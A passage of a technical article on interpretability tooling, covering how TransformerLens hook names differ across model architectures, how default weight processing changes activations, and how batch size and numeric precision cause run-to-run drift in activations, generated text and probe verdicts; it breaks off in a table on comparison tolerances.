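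Larson's description of the new hooks as applied to the real Hugging Face model is only partly true. Llama's adapter uses a component that recomputes attention step by step, because Hugging Face's attention module returns the weights only after the softmax and users also want the scores before it. The component for LayerNorm, the normalisation GPT-2 uses, also does its own calculation by default. Both details come from TransformerLens' reference for the bridge's components, *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*. These parts can therefore still differ from the original. The risk is smaller than before, because many architectures share the same few components and a correction to one reaches all the models that use it.

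HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but the developers intend to remove it in the next major version. By default, HookedTransformer processes the weights it loads and the bridge doesn't, so the same prompt can give different activations in the two classes under the same hook name.

### Where the same name means different things

A common name lets the same code find a tensor in any architecture that has that hook point. Whether the tensor plays the same role in two models depends on how their layers are built.

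**Parallel blocks.** In GPT-2 and Llama, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. If $A$ is attention and $M$ the MLP, each including the normalisation in front of it, a layer computes

$$m_i = x_i + A(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = m_i + M(m_i).$$

Pythia, GPT-J, Phi and Cohere's models instead run the two in parallel:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + A(x_i) + M(x_i).$$

The second design has no $m_i$, so the bridge omits its hook point, `hook_resid_mid`, and code that uses it fails. Both designs have the attention output, `hook_attn_out`, but comparing its effects across them can be misleading. Ablating it in layer 5 of GPT-2 changes the input to that layer's MLP, so the measured effect includes the MLP's response. In Pythia, the input to the same layer's MLP doesn't change. A smaller effect in Pythia might therefore reflect the layout of the layer rather than a less important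 attention layer.

TransformerLens' documentation is inconsistent about `hook_resid_mid`. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists both `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out` as old names for the attention module's output, which would make $m_i$ and $A(x_i)$ the same tensor. The component reference maps `hook_resid_mid` to the input of the second normalisation, which is correct for GPT-2. Users can check this on a GPT-2 layer, where the sum of `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_attn_out` should equal `hook_resid_mid`, apart from rounding.

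**Extra or moved normalisation.** The same check can fail in a model that normalises attention's output before adding it to the stream. Llama normalises the input of attention, while OLMo 2 normalises the output. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module* maps `ln1` and `ln2` to the normalisations after attention and after the MLP, so in OLMo 2 the input of `ln2` is the MLP's output and not $m_i$. Adapters can redirect a hook name to account for this. Gemma 2 normalises both before and after attention, and nnterp's `attentions_output[i]` is the module's output before the second normalisation. To measure how much a layer writes to the stream, a researcher needs the value after that normalisation.

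**Gated MLPs.** GPT-2's MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Llama and Qwen2 use a gated version,

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The bridge's default for Llama points `hook_pre` at $W_{\text{gate}}x$, the input to the activation function. Qwen2's adapter uses the component for ordinary MLPs, whose default points `hook_pre` at $W_{\text{up}}x$. The two tensors have the same kind of shape, so a comparison of Llama and Qwen2 neurons would run without complaint on two different quantities. There is a further trap in Llama. According to the component reference, the hooks inside its MLP run only in compatibility mode with processed weights. An ablation attached there under the default settings would do nothing, and the user could mistake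 this for a finding that the neurons don't matter.

The neuron activations under `hook_post` also differ between architectures. GPT-2's activation function never returns a value below about −0.17, but a gated neuron can be strongly negative, so a rule that counts a GPT-2 neuron as active above some threshold can't be applied unchanged to gated neurons.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral replace the MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. For these layers, the bridge points `hook_pre` at the input of the whole layer and `hook_post` at its output, so code that looks for the most active neurons in `hook_post` would instead return dimensions of the layer's output.

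In grouped-query attention, several heads in a layer share one set of keys and values to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so each key-value head serves four query heads. Patching index 3 of `hook_k` therefore changes one head in GPT-2 but four in Llama (heads 12 to 15). DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models compress keys and values so heavily that the bridge doesn't offer the usual hooks for the inputs to queries, keys and values.

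Mamba, a state-space model, carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates token by token, and it has no attention heads. The bridge keeps the names for the residual stream before and after each layer and calls the part in between a mixer. For Mamba-2, users can calculate an "effective attention" matrix that shows how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. It looks like an attention pattern, but its entries can be negative and its rows don't have to sum to 1. A hook point on the mixer's convolution works while the model processes the prompt but not while it generates text.

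Layers can also differ within one model. IBM's hybrid Granite models have attention in some layers and Mamba-2 in others, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* advises against assuming that the first block is representative. Every layer of Gemma 3 has attention, but in most layers it covers only nearby tokens. On long prompts, an average over all its layers would mix two mechanisms.

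Architectures differ even at the network's input and output. The residual stream entering GPT-2's first layer already contains position information, while Llama's contains only the token embedding, so a probe for word position at that point should do much better on GPT-2. At the output, Cohere's models multiply the logits by a constant, 1/16 by default, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. With that default, a researcher who reads the output of the original unembedding module, before this step, would get logit differences 16 times too large.

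### A worked comparison: GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B

In the IOI patching example, GPT-2 small moves the information about the repeated name to the last position in layers 7 and 8. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama 3.1 8B does this at a similar depth. The prompts and the patching score can stay the same. The hook point can too, because both models run attention and the MLP in sequence and `blocks.{i}.hook_out` is the residual stream after layer *i* in each. Several other things have to change:

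| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12, numbered 0–11 | 32, numbered 0–31 |
| Beginning-of-sequence token from Hugging Face's tokenizer | no | yes |
| Index of the second "Mary" in the clean prompt | 9 | 10 |
| Index of the last token | 15 | 16 |
| Layer after which the model is 75% complete | 8 | 23 |
| Query heads and key-value heads per layer | 12 and 12 | 32 and 8 |

**The beginning-of-sequence token** comes first because it shifts every later position. If the researcher used index 9 for both models, they would patch Llama at the comma before "Mary". The clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to that comma, so the patch would have no effect at any layer, and Llama would appear not to use the repeated name.

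Adjusting the index corrects the position, but the prompts still begin with different tokens, the special token in Llama and the word "After" in GPT-2. This matters because many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token when there is nothing useful to attend to. Adding a beginning-of-sequence token to GPT-2's prompts is better than removing Llama's, because Llama's training text had one. The second "Mary" is then at index 10 in both models. The researcher should also recalculate GPT-2's baseline, since the extra token changes its activations. Library defaults aren't a reliable guide, because HookedTransformer normally adds the token but the OLMo contributors switched it off for OLMoE. Printing the tokens for one prompt per model will reveal a missing token, or a duplicate if both the tokenizer and the library add one.

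Each name, including the space in front of it, also has to be a single token in both models' vocabularies. If a name fails in either model, the researcher should drop it from both sets. Splitting a word into several tokens also affects scoring. nnterp's `Prompt` class tracks the first token of each target word, with and without a preceding space, and Dumas gives "Lon" as a possible first token for "London". The probability of "Lon" includes every other word that starts with that token, so it isn't comparable with the probability from a model that has a single token for "London".

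**Depth** has no single correct conversion. One convention is to divide the number of completed layers by the total, which gives $(\ell+1)/L$ for the output of layer $\ell$ in a model with $L$ layers. Layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 are then at 67% and 75%, corresponding roughly to layers 20 and 23 of Llama, while layer 8 of Llama is at only 28%. But two models need not do the same work at the same fraction of their depth, so the researcher should patch every layer of both models, not only those at matching fractions. If the move in Llama happened at layer 16, it would come later than in GPT-2 by number of layers but earlier by fraction (53%). The researcher should compare layer numbers to study how many steps the computation needs, and fractions to study how the model divides up its layers.

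The score divides an effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. This puts both models on the same scale only if the gap is large. If a model can't solve a prompt, the gap may be close to zero, and a tiny effect then produces a huge score. Researchers should report both baselines and use only prompts that both models get right.

Comparing individual heads is harder because head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 has no particular relation to the head with the same number in Llama. The researcher would have to look for heads with the same function, such as those that attend from the last position to the remaining name and raise its logit when they do. The researcher can patch each head's output separately in both models, but not each head's keys, because one key patch in Llama changes four heads and a strong effect wouldn't show which of them was responsible.

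## Weight processing that changes activations but not predictions

By default, HookedTransformer changes a model's published weights in four steps while loading them, which makes its activations differ from TransformerBridge's. The processed model still gives every next token the same probability as the original.

### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. Its normalisation, LayerNorm, takes a row vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes

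$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = n(x)\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad n(x)=\frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)}.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a bias that the model learned in training. The next operation is always a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ entry by entry is the same as multiplying by the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$, so

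$$\mathrm{LN}(x)W+b = n(x)\,W' + b', \qquad W'=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W, \qquad b'=b+\beta W.$$

The library stores $W'$ and $b'$ and keeps only $n(x)$ as the normalisation. Since the entries of $n(x)$ sum to zero, it can also subtract the mean of each column of $W'$ from that column without changing the result.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also puts the subtraction of the mean into the matrix, but it writes vectors as rows and prints the two matrices in the order for column vectors. Copying the formula literally would scale by $\gamma$ before subtracting the mean instead of after, which gives a different answer unless all the entries of $\gamma$ are equal.

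Folding can't remove the division by $\sigma(x)$, because $\sigma$ depends on the input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which measures connections between components from the weights alone, describes the remaining step as multiplying the whole vector at each position by one number.

### Centring the writing weights

Every attention layer and MLP ends with a linear layer that adds $hW_{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $h$ is the linear layer's input. Centring subtracts the mean of each row of $W_{\text{out}}$ from that row, and the mean of $b_{\text{out}}$ from $b_{\text{out}}$, so the entries of the linear layer's output sum to zero. The library also centres the token and position embeddings in this way.

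Subtracting the mean doesn't change GPT-2's predictions because LayerNorm subtracts it anyway: $\mathrm{LN}(x+k\mathbf{1})=\mathrm{LN}(x)$ for any number $k$. According to *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023), the residual stream has zero mean at every layer only if the embedding and everything added later have zero mean, so the step has to cover all of them. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) confirms that this works for every LayerNorm in a model like GPT-2, including the one after the last layer.

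Many newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries and doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}\odot\gamma.$$

Suppose the residual stream has only four entries, (3, 1, 2, 2), whose mean is 2. The table leaves out $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

| | Original weights | Centred writing weights |
|---|---|---|
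| Residual vector | (3, 1, 2, 2) | (1, −1, 0, 0) |
| Output of LayerNorm | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) |
| Output of RMSNorm | (1.41, 0.47, 0.94, 0.94) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) |
| Reading of a probe with direction (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |

Centring does not change the next layer's input in a model with LayerNorm. In a model with RMSNorm, it would change that input and therefore the model's predictions, because it would delete any information the model stores in the mean.

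Folding $\gamma$ into the next matrix remains valid under RMSNorm, but according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, bias folding and centring of the folded matrix should be turned off. Papers that study both LayerNorm and RMSNorm models need to distinguish the steps that apply to each. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), for instance, describes the LayerNorm version in its appendix, but the models it studies include Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which both use RMSNorm. A team replicating the study would have to work out which steps apply to those two models.

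### Centring the unembedding and folding the value biases

The unembedding matrix has one column per token in the vocabulary. Centring it subtracts from each row that row's mean, which lowers every logit at a given position by the same amount $c$. The softmax cancels this:

$$\frac{e^{z_t-c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s-c}}=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

The logits change, but the probabilities, the loss and the difference between any two logits stay the same. The average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on the IOI task therefore doesn't depend on this step. Gemma 2 is an exception because it applies a function that limits the size of its logits before the softmax, so the constant no longer cancels.

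The last step concerns attention. Each head computes a value vector at every position $j$ from the normalised stream $n_j$, then averages these vectors with its attention weights $A_{ij}$. The weights for each position $i$ sum to one, so the head's value bias $b_V$ passes through the average unchanged:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(n_jW_V+b_V)=\sum_j A_{ij}\,n_jW_V+b_V.$$

Whatever the head attends to, its bias adds the same vector $b_VW_O$ to the layer's output. The library sets every $b_V$ to zero and collects these constants in the layer's output bias:

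$$b_O'=b_O+\sum_h b_V^{h}W_O^{h}.$$

### Moving probes, steering vectors and SAEs between the two versions

In a model with LayerNorm, the four steps together have these effects:

| Activation | Effect of the default processing |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | each vector loses its mean |
| Output of a LayerNorm | loses $\gamma$ and $\beta$ |
| Queries, keys, attention patterns, MLP neurons | none |
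| Values, and each head's average of them | lose the constant $b_V$ |
| Logits | lose their mean at each position |

A probe on the residual stream with weights $w$ outputs $w\cdot x$ on raw activations and $w\cdot x-\mu(x)\sum_i w_i$ on centred ones. The difference depends on the input, so adjusting the probe's threshold won't generally correct it. If the probe was trained on centred activations, subtracting the mean of $w$ from each of its entries makes it give the same output on raw ones. A probe trained on raw activations has no such fix, because it may rely on the mean $\mu(x)$, which centring removes. GPT-2's own layers never receive that mean, so such a probe could be accurate without showing anything about what the model uses.

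A **steering vector** is a vector that a researcher adds to an activation to push the model's behaviour in some direction. On the residual stream of a LayerNorm model, the same vector has the same effect in the original and processed versions, since their streams differ only by a multiple of $\mathbf{1}$ that the next LayerNorm removes. But researchers sometimes scale the vector to a fraction of the stream's length, and centring shortens the stream. For example, centring (3, 1, 2, 2) gives (1, −1, 0, 0) and reduces the length from 4.24 to 1.41, so a steering vector scaled to half the stream's length would be a third as long in the processed model. At the output of a LayerNorm, the researcher would also have to divide the vector by $\gamma$ to get the same effect in the processed model.

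Centring activation vectors can substantially change their cosine similarity. For example, the raw vectors (3, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3, 1) have a similarity of 0.89, mostly because both have a mean of 2. After centring, they become (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and their similarity is 0.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) decides which features are active by comparing weighted sums of the activation with thresholds. If it was trained on activations from a model with processed weights, activations from the unprocessed model shift each sum by a different amount, switching some features on and others off. Subtracting the mean from each residual vector before passing it to the SAE solves this. Users need to know to do this, so the SAE's configuration file should record how the model was loaded.

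Weight processing can also change the results of interventions, even though it preserves the predictions of an untouched model. Zeroing a head's averaged values in the raw model removes its constant $b_VW_O$. In the processed model, that constant is part of the layer's output bias and remains after the ablation, so the two experiments can give different logit differences for the same head. Mean ablation and activation patching avoid this problem because the original and replacement values both contain the constant in the raw model and both lack it in the processed one.

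### Why researchers process the weights

One reason is direct logit attribution, which divides a token's logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. If the final stream is a sum of contributions $c_i$ from the embedding, heads, MLPs and biases, and $u'_t$ is the token's column in the folded unembedding, then

$$\text{logit}_t=\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\sum_i c_i\cdot u'_t+b'_t.$$

Using the unfolded column leaves out $\gamma$. Suppose a head writes (1, −1, 0, 0), the token's unfolded column is (1, 1, 0, 0), and $\gamma$ is (2, 1, 1, 1). The head's contribution is then 0 with the unfolded column. Multiplying the column by $\gamma$ gives (2, 1, 0, 0) and a contribution of 1 before the division by $\sigma$, so the head does raise the logit. A researcher could multiply by $\gamma$ by hand, but is less likely to leave it out if it is already folded into the weights.

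The formula treats $\sigma(x)$ as fixed, although every contribution affects it. According to *further comments*, the TransformerLens file that derives these steps, this is mostly harmless but deserves thought when a circuit accounts for a substantial fraction of the residual stream's norm.

Centring the unembedding also helps with attribution. A component that raises every logit equally does not change the prediction, but in the raw model it appears to support whichever token the researcher looks at.

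The other reason is to analyse the weights without running the model. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) both processed the weights so that the cosine similarities they computed would average zero. Otherwise, a shared component that LayerNorm removes can make two neurons look related.

The Composition Score, a common measure of how strongly one attention head feeds into a later one, divides the size of the product of their matrices by the sizes of the two matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) reports that this score changes substantially under weight processing. The paper's alternative compares only the directions that each head reads from and writes to. It is less sensitive to scale, but folding can still alter it,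 because multiplying by a $\gamma$ with unequal entries can change those directions.

### The changed default in TransformerLens 3

For years, loading GPT-2 with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained` processed the weights by default. TransformerBridge keeps Hugging Face's raw weights unless the user asks for the processing.

Suppose a paper applied a probe to the residual stream using the older class:

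```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
score = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"][0, -1] @ probe
```

A second team follows the current documentation and changes only the first line:

```python
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2")
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt)
score = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"][0, -1] @ probe
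```

The model, prompt, hook name and probe are all the same, and the code raises no error. If the stream held the four-entry vector from the table, the paper would report a score of 0 and the second team would get 4. The obvious check, comparing the two models' predictions, wouldn't reveal the cause, because the probabilities agree. The second team needs one more line before running the model:

```python
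model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

This call applies the same four steps as the old default. It changes the weights in place and can't be undone, so a user who wants the raw weights back has to reload the model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* also warns against calling it twice. With `no_processing=True`, the call sets up the old hook names but leaves the weights unchanged. To repeat a TransformerBridge result in the older class, a team can load the model with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing`.

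When two sets of activations disagree, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* suggests starting with `no_processing=True` and then switching on one step at a time until the difference appears. It is written for developers comparing the bridge with Hugging Face's model, but the method suits replications equally well. The comparison should use log probabilities rather than logits, since centring the unembedding is supposed to shift the logits. A simpler test works for activations saved from a LayerNorm model with no record of how it was loaded. If the entries of every residual vector average almost exactly zero, the weights that write to the residual stream were probably centred.

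Recording the options in the loading call isn't always enough, because HookedTransformer overrides some of them. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a copy of the class's source code, shows several cases in which it logs a warning and continues:

- in mixture-of-experts models, it doesn't fold the normalisation;
- in OLMo 2, because of where that model normalises, it neither folds the normalisation nor centres the writing weights;
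- in models that limit the size of their logits, such as Gemma 2, it doesn't centre the unembedding.

The same code includes advice against processing weights at reduced precision, because rounding error means the rewritten weights no longer give exactly the same result as the originals. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives similar advice for mixture-of-experts models, where a small error can send a token to a different expert.

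Some published code states its choices. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a library that reads predictions from a model's intermediate layers, loads GPT-2 with `fold_ln=False` and explains in a comment that the lens applies the final normalisation itself. The code in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* sets `fold_ln=True` and `center_unembed=False`, but leaves the centring of writing weights and the folding of value biases to TransformerLens's defaults. Anyone reproducing the experiment would therefore need both the script and the TransformerLens version to know which weights it used.

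## Numerical differences between runs

Two runs can give slightly different activations even if they use the same script, prompts and processed weights. Computers round the result of almost every addition, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. GPU software orders the additions for speed, so the order can change with the batch size, the hardware or the software version.

### Why the order of addition matters

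Large language models usually run in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, the only numbers it can represent are the even integers. The sum 256 + 1 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Therefore

$$(256+1)+1 = 256, \qquad 256+(1+1)=258.$$

In ordinary arithmetic, addition is associative, which means that the grouping makes no difference. Floating-point addition is not associative.

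Most entries of an activation come from sums of hundreds or thousands of products. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) explains that GPUs typically add these products in 32-bit format (fp32) and round the total to 16 bits at the end. This makes the errors much smaller than in the example, but two fp32 totals that differ only in the last digit can still round to different bf16 numbers. Some newer GPUs also round a few of the intermediate totals to 16 bits, which PyTorch allows by default for bf16.

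### What changes the order

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that a language model's forward pass hardly ever has GPU cores add their results as they finish. The unpredictable order of such additions is a common explanation for differences between runs, but on this account it is wrong for the forward pass. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time.

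The AI company's researchers instead attribute the differences to batch size. When a GPU normalises many vectors at once, it can give each vector to one core, which adds up the entries from start to finish. If there are fewer vectors than cores, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each vector among several cores and add their partial sums at the end. The numbers for the same prompt can therefore be grouped differently for addition when it runs alone and when it runs in a batch of 32.

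Matrix multiplication and attention have the same problem. During text generation, attention sums over all earlier tokens. A typical kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250, or into two groups of 500 if the batch is large enough to keep the GPU busy. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) shows a kernel that calculates the number of groups from the batch size.

Other parts of the setup can also change the order:

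- Different types of GPU may use different instructions and block sizes. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical bits across devices or across its own releases.
- When several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each may compute a partial sum, so two GPUs and four GPUs group the terms differently.
- Fused attention and step-by-step attention add in different orders. A researcher who switches to the step-by-step version to see attention patterns may therefore slightly change all the later activations.
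- An engine may process cached tokens separately from new ones. With blocks of 32, Thinking Machines Lab calculates that 80 cached and 48 new tokens take five blocks, while the same 128 tokens processed together take four.

### Batch-invariant kernels and their cost

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one example doesn't depend on how many other examples are in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The attention kernel splits tokens into groups of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of groups, so 1,000 tokens always become three groups of 256 and one of 232.

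To test the kernels, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", always taking the most likely next token. With ordinary kernels, they got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the new kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

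The cost was speed. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Later estimates of the cost vary widely:

- *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output slowed a whole batch by 56%.
- *CoRun* (2026) measured individual matrix multiplications that took up to 36.2 times as long.
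- *EigenAI* (2026), a company's description of its own system, gives an increase in response time of only about 1.8%.

These figures come from different hardware and measure different things, so none of them predicts the overhead in another setup. vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, now offer batch-invariant modes, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the work on SGLang. Batch-invariant kernels alone may not be enough, because *Vosti* (2026) points out that an engine's scheduler and cache also have to give the kernels the same inputs each time.

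### How far generated text can drift

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (originally titled *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*), by Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), measured how much these differences affect benchmark scores. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The models always chose the most likely token, so in theory every setup should have produced the same answers.

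The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on AIME'24 (a set of competition mathematics problems) across the 12 setups. The two DeepSeek models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The third format, fp16, uses 16 bits like bf16 but is more precise.

| Model | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
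| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviations never exceeded 1.6 points. Even so, over 90% of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's MATH500 answers differed somewhere between setups in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32.

Answers diverge when two tokens are almost tied. In one of the team's bf16 examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The first pair corresponds to logits 0.125 apart, the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, rounding one of them to the next number would create the tie.

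Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than with large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Yuan and colleagues suggest a reason for each difference but don't test them. They also attribute the order of addition to thread scheduling, an explanation Thinking Machines Lab rejects. The measurements are valid whichever explanation is correct, because Yuan and colleagues changed the batch size and hardware deliberately.

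They recommend fp32 for anyone who reports a single run. Fp32 takes about twice the memory and time of bf16, so they also built LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 for each calculation. With LayerCast, memory use was 34% lower than with full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

### What the noise does to activations and probes

Yuan and colleagues studied only outputs, but Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured differences in activations and how the differences affect probes. Khatri ran Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in all three formats. The residual stream was recorded at four depths and four positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

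Khatri then trained 768 probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones or spam messages from genuine ones. Each probe learned from activations at batch size 4 in one format, and Khatri tested it on activations from the other setups. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the same activation in two runs, their relative distance is $\lVert x_a-x_b\rVert/\lVert x_a\rVert$. The table shows what happened when only the batch size changed:

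| | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median relative distance at the end of the prompt | 0 to 0.0000005 | 0.0013 to 0.0017 | 0.005 to 0.013 |
| Examples with a different first generated token | 0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Examples with a different 20th token | 0% | 3.6% | 25.1% |
| Probe verdicts that flipped at the end of the prompt | 0% | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| Probe verdicts that flipped at the 20th token | 0% | 0.6% | 3.6% |

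At the end of the prompt, the differences look like pure rounding noise. They were about eight times smaller in fp16 than in bf16, as expected, because fp16 has three more bits of precision ($2^3=8$). Increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 changed the activations no more than increasing it from 4 to 8, and the noise grew little with depth.

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 changed the activations slightly more (0.0049) than switching from fp32 to bf16 (0.0044). This can happen because both runs in the batch-size comparison contain bf16 rounding errors, while only one run in the precision comparison does.

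fp16 is more precise than bf16 but has a smaller range. Its largest number is 65,504, which Gemma's activations exceeded. From the middle of the network onwards, every recorded activation was NaN, the code for an invalid number, so Khatri excluded Gemma's fp16 runs. bf16 avoids this failure because its range is nearly the same as that of fp32.

During generation, the noise sometimes changed which token the model chose, and from then on the two runs processed different text. Across all comparisons of batch size and format, 0.076% of probe verdicts flipped at the end of the prompt and 2.8% at the 20th generated token. At the 20th token, the flip rate was 0.15% for examples whose recorded tokens matched between runs and 12.9% for the others, so about 96% of the flips there came from examples where the text differed.

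A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the score $s=w\cdot x+b$ and classifies it by the sign of $s$. If rounding changes $x$ by $\delta$, the score changes by $w\cdot\delta$. The classification flips only if this change is larger than $|s|$ and has the opposite sign, so $s$ must already be close to zero. The model's top-ranked next token changes more easily because the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens and the top two scores are often close. In bf16, changing the batch size changed the top-ranked token 15 times as often as it changed a probe's classification on the same activations.

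Many of these flips do not show up in accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because roughly as many verdicts became right as became wrong. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts example by example.

The result for prompts is reassuring, and it agrees with what Khatri and Chan saw when they reproduced safety probes. But the tasks were fairly easy and the batches small. A safety monitor that must keep false alarms rare may have more cases near its threshold, and Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive to numerical differences. Khatri also trained each probe only once, so the study doesn't show whether retraining the probe would cause more flips or fewer. The exact agreement in fp32 may not hold on other GPUs or with other kernels.

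### Mixture-of-experts models

All three of Khatri's models are dense, so every token uses all the weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token to the experts with the highest scores, so a tiny error can change which weights the token uses.

*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training such models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another. In the form of routing that Qwen3 uses, the layer's output is

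$$y=\sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{s_j}},$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $s_i$ is the router's score for expert $i$ and $E_i(x)$ is that expert's output. Suppose the scores of experts 2, 7 and 8 are 2.000, 1.501 and 1.500. Expert 7 then has a weight of 0.38. If rounding lowers its score by 0.002, expert 8 takes its place, and 38% of the weighted sum now comes from a different set of weights.

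Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training framework. The two programs chose different experts in about 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Two runs of the same program should differ less, because they share most of their code.

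Ma and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to each token, using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. The two models differ in more than their routing, so this comparison doesn't prove that routing caused the gap. When they forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the mixture-of-experts model's divergence halved to 0.00075, which is better evidence that routing contributed.

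TransformerLens compared Mixtral's logits in half precision with those of the default model and found a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute error. This is much smaller than a logit difference such as the 3.56 in the IOI task. However, a standard deviation over many logits is a poor measure of the error on the rare tokens that switch experts, and TransformerLens does not report the largest error or the prompts. It recommends higher precision for users who need smaller errors.

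Interpretability researchers could also save a record of which experts were chosen for each token and reuse those choices, as Ma and colleagues did. For a model with 48 layers and eight experts per token, the record of a 2,048-token prompt would take up about 3 MB. By reusing the choices in a patching experiment, researchers could measure how much of the patch's effect comes from sending tokens to different experts.

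Other prompts in a batch can affect the result in ways besides rounding. *DiFR* (2025) notes that some models limit how many tokens an expert can take, so which expert processes a token may depend on what else is in the batch. Higher precision doesn't remove this dependence.

### Choosing a tolerance

PyTorch's `assert_close` function treats two numbers as equal if

$$|a-b|\le \text{atol}+\text{rtol}\cdot|b|,$$

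and a comparison of two tensors fails if any pair of entries fails. The default absolute tolerance, atol, is 0.00001 for these formats. The relative tolerance, rtol, depends on the format:

| | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
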